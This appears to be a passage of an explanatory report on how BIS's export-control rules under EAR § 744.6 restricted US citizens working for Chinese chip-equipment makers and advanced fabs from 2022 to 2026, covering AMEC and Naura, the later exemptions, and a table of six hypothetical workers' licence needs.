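Etchers brought in about 80% of AMEC's revenue in 2024. The company also makes machines for producing LEDs and has expanded into machines that deposit thin films on wafers. It sold its first low-pressure deposition tools in 2024. By August 2026 it had developed 54 types of equipment, 26 of them etchers, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). More than 220 production lines worldwide were using its machines.

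Naura is larger than AMEC. Its revenue rose from about 14.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 22.1 billion in 2023 and 29.8 billion in 2024. It makes etching, deposition, heat-treatment and cleaning machines for chip factories, but it also sells battery-making equipment and electronic components, so not all of that growth came from chipmaking equipment.

AMEC's revenue grew about as fast before the rule as after it. 中微公司's *2022 年半年度报告* (2022) gives average growth of more than 35% a year over the previous decade, compared with about 38% a year from 2022 to 2025. This growth does not prove that the toolmakers never needed their American staff, because the rule may have held AMEC back while other forces pushed it forward.

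Demand was one such force. In September 2024, the broker Huajin Securities relayed a report in *长存加速转向国产设备，刻蚀设备龙头显著受益* (2024) that YMTC had replaced some of its American machines with ones from AMEC and Naura. US controls had removed much of the toolmakers' foreign competition in the most advanced Chinese fabs. AMEC attributed the near-doubling of its research spending in 2024 to a sharp rise in demand for new kinds of machine. In early 2023, however, YMTC reportedly cut its orders from Naura by 70%, so the controls did not help straight away.

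State money matters too, though direct grants explain little of AMEC's growth. The grants it reports as non-recurring income fell from 183 million yuan in 2022 to 46 million in 2024, when they equaled about 0.5% of revenue. These figures leave out grants AMEC treats as part of its normal business. State-owned investors also hold at least 29% of the company, and one of them, the second phase of China's national chip fund, has financed fabs that buy the kind of machines AMEC makes.

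AMEC's growth is a poor test of the effect of losing American staff, because the five Americans who left its core technical list stayed on the payroll. Their colleagues could still consult them, and the company had ten months to prepare successors before the first changes in August 2023. Naura's notice was more abrupt, but nobody can judge the effect of the interruption from its sales without knowing how many engineers stopped work and for how long.

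## What Washington relaxed, and for whom

BIS relaxed the rule in stages over the next 13 months. It gave some multinational companies with plants in China temporary permission to carry on. On October 28, 2022, it said the rule did not apply to the work of clerks and many engineers. In November 2023 it exempted Americans employed by companies from the US and allied countries. An American who repairs foreign tools for a Chinese-owned advanced fab still needs a licence.

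### One-year letters for multinationals

The October 2022 rule covered every advanced fab in China, including any owned by American, South Korean or Taiwanese companies. Thea Kendler, BIS's assistant secretary for export administration, held a public briefing on October 13. According to the *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), a multinational's plant might need a licence just to continue production, depending on whether it used items subject to the EAR or involved a US person.

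The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with urgent cases by letter. After reports that multinationals had received permission to continue for one year, its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) confirmed that BIS had authorised continued operations "in limited circumstance", but did not name the companies. The holder of a letter was to give its suppliers a copy, and together they had to work out whether a particular transaction met the terms.

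Other letters protected supply chains. One company, which exported parts and technology to China for machines that grow silicon crystals, told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that it had advised its engineers to stop all operations and that its supply-chain staff had no work. BIS (2023) replied that it had authorised some transactions of this type, but that confidentiality requirements barred it from confirming whether this company had received a letter. It said it aimed to restrict toolmaking by China's own companies. The letters were therefore little help to Americans working for YMTC.

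Many companies wanted a more permanent arrangement, and one asked for letters that lasted two years. BIS agreed that the one-year letters were only a short-term measure. It suggested ordinary licences, which generally last four years, or its "validated end user" programme, under which it approves particular recipients in advance.

### The answers of October 28

For the first three weeks, companies had to guess what BIS meant by "facilitate" and "servicing". Kendler had received more than 100 questions before her briefing. When some people asked whether US passport holders in chip factories counted as US persons, she referred them to the definition, which plainly includes them. She repeated that the rule covered facilitating a shipment but did not explain what that involved.

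BIS did so in its written answers of October 28. The rule applied to US persons who did any of the following with foreign items for an advanced fab in China:

- authorised a shipment or transfer;
- made the delivery;
- serviced the items, which includes maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing them.

Clerical work, such as arranging a shipment or preparing financial documents, did not need a licence. Neither did carrying out someone else's decision to approve a delivery, or development and production work not directly related to supplying or servicing specific items. BIS added that the exemption might not protect someone if there was evidence that they knew of a violation. It later wrote the exemption into § 744.6, but the current eCFR text omits this condition.

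Under the answers, two buildings on the same campus also counted as separate facilities, so an American could work on foreign tools in a building that made only older chips, after checking that the tools were not for the advanced-chip building next door. The rule did not cover plants that only assembled, tested or packaged finished chips.

Anyone who did need a licence could apply through BIS's online system, which was designed mainly for shipments of goods. BIS told applicants to select "reexport" and type "U.S. person activity" in the special-purpose box.

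It took another year for BIS to define "facilitate". In its 2023 replies to public comments, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained the word as making something easier "by helping to bring about" the shipment. It listed five activities that did not count if clerical staff did them only to carry out a decision-maker's decision:

- back-office services such as IT, finance and human resources;
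- taking and processing orders;
- invoicing and collecting payment;
- legal advice on complying with the rules;
- referring business to people who are not US persons.

The last of these clearly departs from the Treasury's sanctions rules, which treat such a referral as facilitation. A company guided by those rules in October 2022 would have kept its American staff away from work that BIS turned out to allow.

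The exemptions apply only to the chip paragraphs of § 744.6. BIS warned that anyone who had acquired controlled technology or source code in the United States might need a licence to release it to Chinese nationals. An engineer who had learned a process at an American chip company could therefore legally keep a job in Wuhan but break the law by teaching it to colleagues without a licence. This restriction applies regardless of the engineer's nationality.

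### The exclusions of November 2023

BIS received 43 comments about chipmaking on the October 2022 package, and replaced much of the rule with a new version that took effect on November 17, 2023. The new version merged nine paragraphs on US persons into three and added several exclusions.

The most important exemption, § 744.6(d)(4), covers individual US persons who work for a company headquartered in the United States or in a country on lists A:5 and A:6, as long as no company from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country owns a majority of it. BIS did not want the rules to discourage such companies from employing Americans. It also argued that the governments of close allies had suitable controls of their own or might introduce them.

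The exclusion depends on whom the person is working for at the time. BIS gave the example of a freelancer who works for both an allied-country company and one from elsewhere, and who needs a licence only for the second job. The exclusion also covers only individuals, so an American company still has to consider whether it needs its own licence.

BIS also narrowed the two paragraphs on supplying and servicing fabs. They had applied to any advanced fab in China, but from November 2023 they applied only to those of companies headquartered in China or Macau, which helped foreign-owned fabs. Americans were also allowed to install and service the foreign machines on BIS's list of advanced tools if the fab made only older chips.

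For Americans at Chinese companies, however, parts of the new rule were stricter. In 2022, the special list, which applies whatever the tool's intended use, had consisted of certain deposition machines. BIS now added several other kinds, including:

- some etching and lithography machines;
- annealing machines, which heat wafers to repair defects;
- cleaning machines;
- equipment for making and inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography.

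An American at a Chinese trading company now needed a licence to ship these kinds of foreign machines, even if the buyer made only older chips.

BIS also extended the paragraph on these tools beyond China and Macau to the other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. It specified that servicing includes installation. The rule now covered research fabs that carry out early production steps, even if they do not manufacture in volume, but still excluded sites that only develop chips.

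### Six Americans under the three texts

The table below shows how these changes would affect six hypothetical US citizens, depending on their jobs. In each case, the fab is Chinese-owned and advanced, and the tools are foreign machines not subject to the EAR.

| US citizen's work | Text of October 7, 2022 | Answers of October 28, 2022 | Rule of November 17, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician at the fab who services a tool | Licence | Licence | Licence |
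| Process engineer at the fab who neither orders nor services tools | Unclear | No licence | No licence |
| Executive at the fab who approves tool deliveries | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Clerk at the fab who arranges shipments | Probably a licence | No licence | No licence |
| Dutch toolmaker's field engineer who services a tool at the fab | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| Designer at a Chinese toolmaker | Unclear | Probably no licence | No licence for the design work itself |

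The fab's technician and the Dutch company's field engineer may do the same repair on the same machine, but since November 2023 only the technician has needed a licence, because the technician works for the fab. A technician who moved to the Dutch company would no longer need one. An American spare part would still need a licence under § 744.23, whoever carried it.

Process engineers are exempt only if they do not maintain or repair the machines. Adjusting the temperature or gas flow in a production recipe does not seem to count as maintenance or repair, but in many fabs the people who make these adjustments also help diagnose faulty tools. BIS did not explain how to distinguish process work from maintenance.

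BIS advised US persons at multinational companies that they could comply by "simply excluding themselves" from restricted activities, an option open to executives, at least in theory. But when a commenter asked whether BIS would presume that chief executives and board members had facilitated a transaction they knew nothing about, it replied that this would depend on the case. It would consider what they knew or should have known, and restricting the information that normally reached them could itself be a violation if the purpose was to avoid the licence requirement. An American running a Chinese toolmaker such as AMEC could let a colleague decide on restricted deliveries, but would risk a violation by arranging not to be told about them.

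The position of US persons who design chipmaking equipment in China became clearer only in 2023. A commenter had asked whether a customer's certificate would be enough to show that an item would not be used to develop or produce such equipment there. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that § 744.6(c)(2) contained no control on US persons for that end use. Designing an etching machine in Beijing is therefore not in itself a restricted activity for a US person.

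BIS treated shipping differently, telling another commenter that a US person might need a licence to send foreign items to China for use in making such equipment, depending on the item and its use. Technology counts as an item, so a designer who sent controlled drawings to another company in China might be making a restricted transfer.

On this reading, Naura's October 2022 notice stopped a good deal of work that § 744.6 did not prohibit, though Naura could not have been certain of that at the time. Naura also had to consider § 744.23, which restricted the supply of American parts and technology for making chip tools in China. But that section applied to engineers of every nationality, so it was not a reason to single out Americans.

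In the same reply about shipping, BIS warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for directing US persons to do such work, and cited its December 2022 additions as an example. A Chinese employer that misjudged the rule therefore risked its own access to American goods as well as its employee's freedom.

### Complaints from industry

Several commenters argued that the rule had led companies to stop more activity than it required. One predicted that a company unable to find out whether a fab was advanced would most likely abandon the deal, or lose it while waiting for a licence it might not need. BIS shared the concern. It said it had seen the same reaction to its rules on military customers, and that the problem had eased considerably after it published guidance. It expected the same for § 744.23 and the controls on US persons.

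Another commenter complained that the rule had disrupted supply chains by forcing companies to end existing activities in China. BIS replied that it "regrets that companies may have paused or ceased activities" that the rule did not restrict, and encouraged them to ask when they were unsure.

This is good evidence that BIS knew some companies might have over-complied, but it does not show how many people lost their jobs unnecessarily. BIS wrote about business activities in general and did not mention staff. Some of the Americans YMTC had already asked to leave may have been process engineers, whom the October 28 answers would have allowed to stay, and others may have serviced tools. BIS's comparison with the military rules is also less reassuring about people than about goods, because a resignation is harder to reverse than a paused shipment.

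Companies also asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to publish the names of the fabs that made advanced chips, which would have removed much of the guesswork. BIS supported the idea, and in response to these requests, its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) pointed to new Entity List additions published at the same time. But BIS told companies to keep making their own checks, so a fab's absence from the list does not clear it.

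One commenter objected that no US ally had told its citizens that helping an advanced Chinese fab could amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction, even though allies had long had similar powers over weapons-related work. BIS did not dispute this, but replied that it had revised § 744.6 to avoid unduly undermining Americans' ability to work for US and allied companies.

The exclusion answers only part of the objection. Toolmakers from allied countries no longer have to treat their American engineers differently from the others, but the exclusion does not stop a Chinese fab from replacing an American technician with a Dutch or Japanese one, whom § 744.6 does not cover outside the United States. Japan added advanced chipmaking equipment to its export control list in July 2023, which restricts the supply of machines but does not ban Japanese citizens from working on them.

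A commenter called the restrictions on US persons extremely broad, particularly at the Chinese branches of multinationals from the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS responded by excluding US persons employed by US and allied companies from the restrictions, but not those at Chinese companies, whose work was the main target.

### Licences and the law in late 2026

Americans who still need a licence face a presumption of denial if the work is for a Chinese company, though BIS has changed the exceptions. Under the November 2023 text, BIS would presume approval for activities involving a foreign item that performed the same function as one subject to the EAR. Since these paragraphs of § 744.6 cover only items outside the EAR, that exception could have applied to work involving any foreign tool with an American equivalent.

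The version in force in August 2026 is less generous. BIS reviews an application case by case if the applicant shows that US persons may already supply or service an equivalent item without a licence under these paragraphs. It then considers the level of the technology, the customers, the applicant's compliance plans and any existing contracts. The confidentiality requirements that BIS cited for its one-year letters make it hard for outsiders to tell how often such applications succeed.

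In August 2026, the eCFR still contained the exclusions for employees of US and allied companies, for clerical work, and for activities unconnected with supplying or servicing tools. Other parts of § 744.6 had broadened since the November 2023 text. All three paragraphs now apply to every arms-embargoed country, and the two on fabs cover companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries, even if their own headquarters is elsewhere. BIS has also added an exclusion for US law enforcement and intelligence operations.

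The December 2024 rule may make § 744.6 less important because it extended US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made chip tools that are made with American technology or contain chips made with it. The chip paragraphs of § 744.6 do not apply to those tools, so the restrictions on Americans now matter most for foreign tools still outside that jurisdiction.

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued another major rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mainly concerns computing power. It introduces a licence requirement for advanced chips going to data centres, wherever they are, that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor the list of changes in a law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote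 Access* (2026), mentions US persons' work at chip factories, so the August 2026 version of the restrictions on US persons probably still applies.
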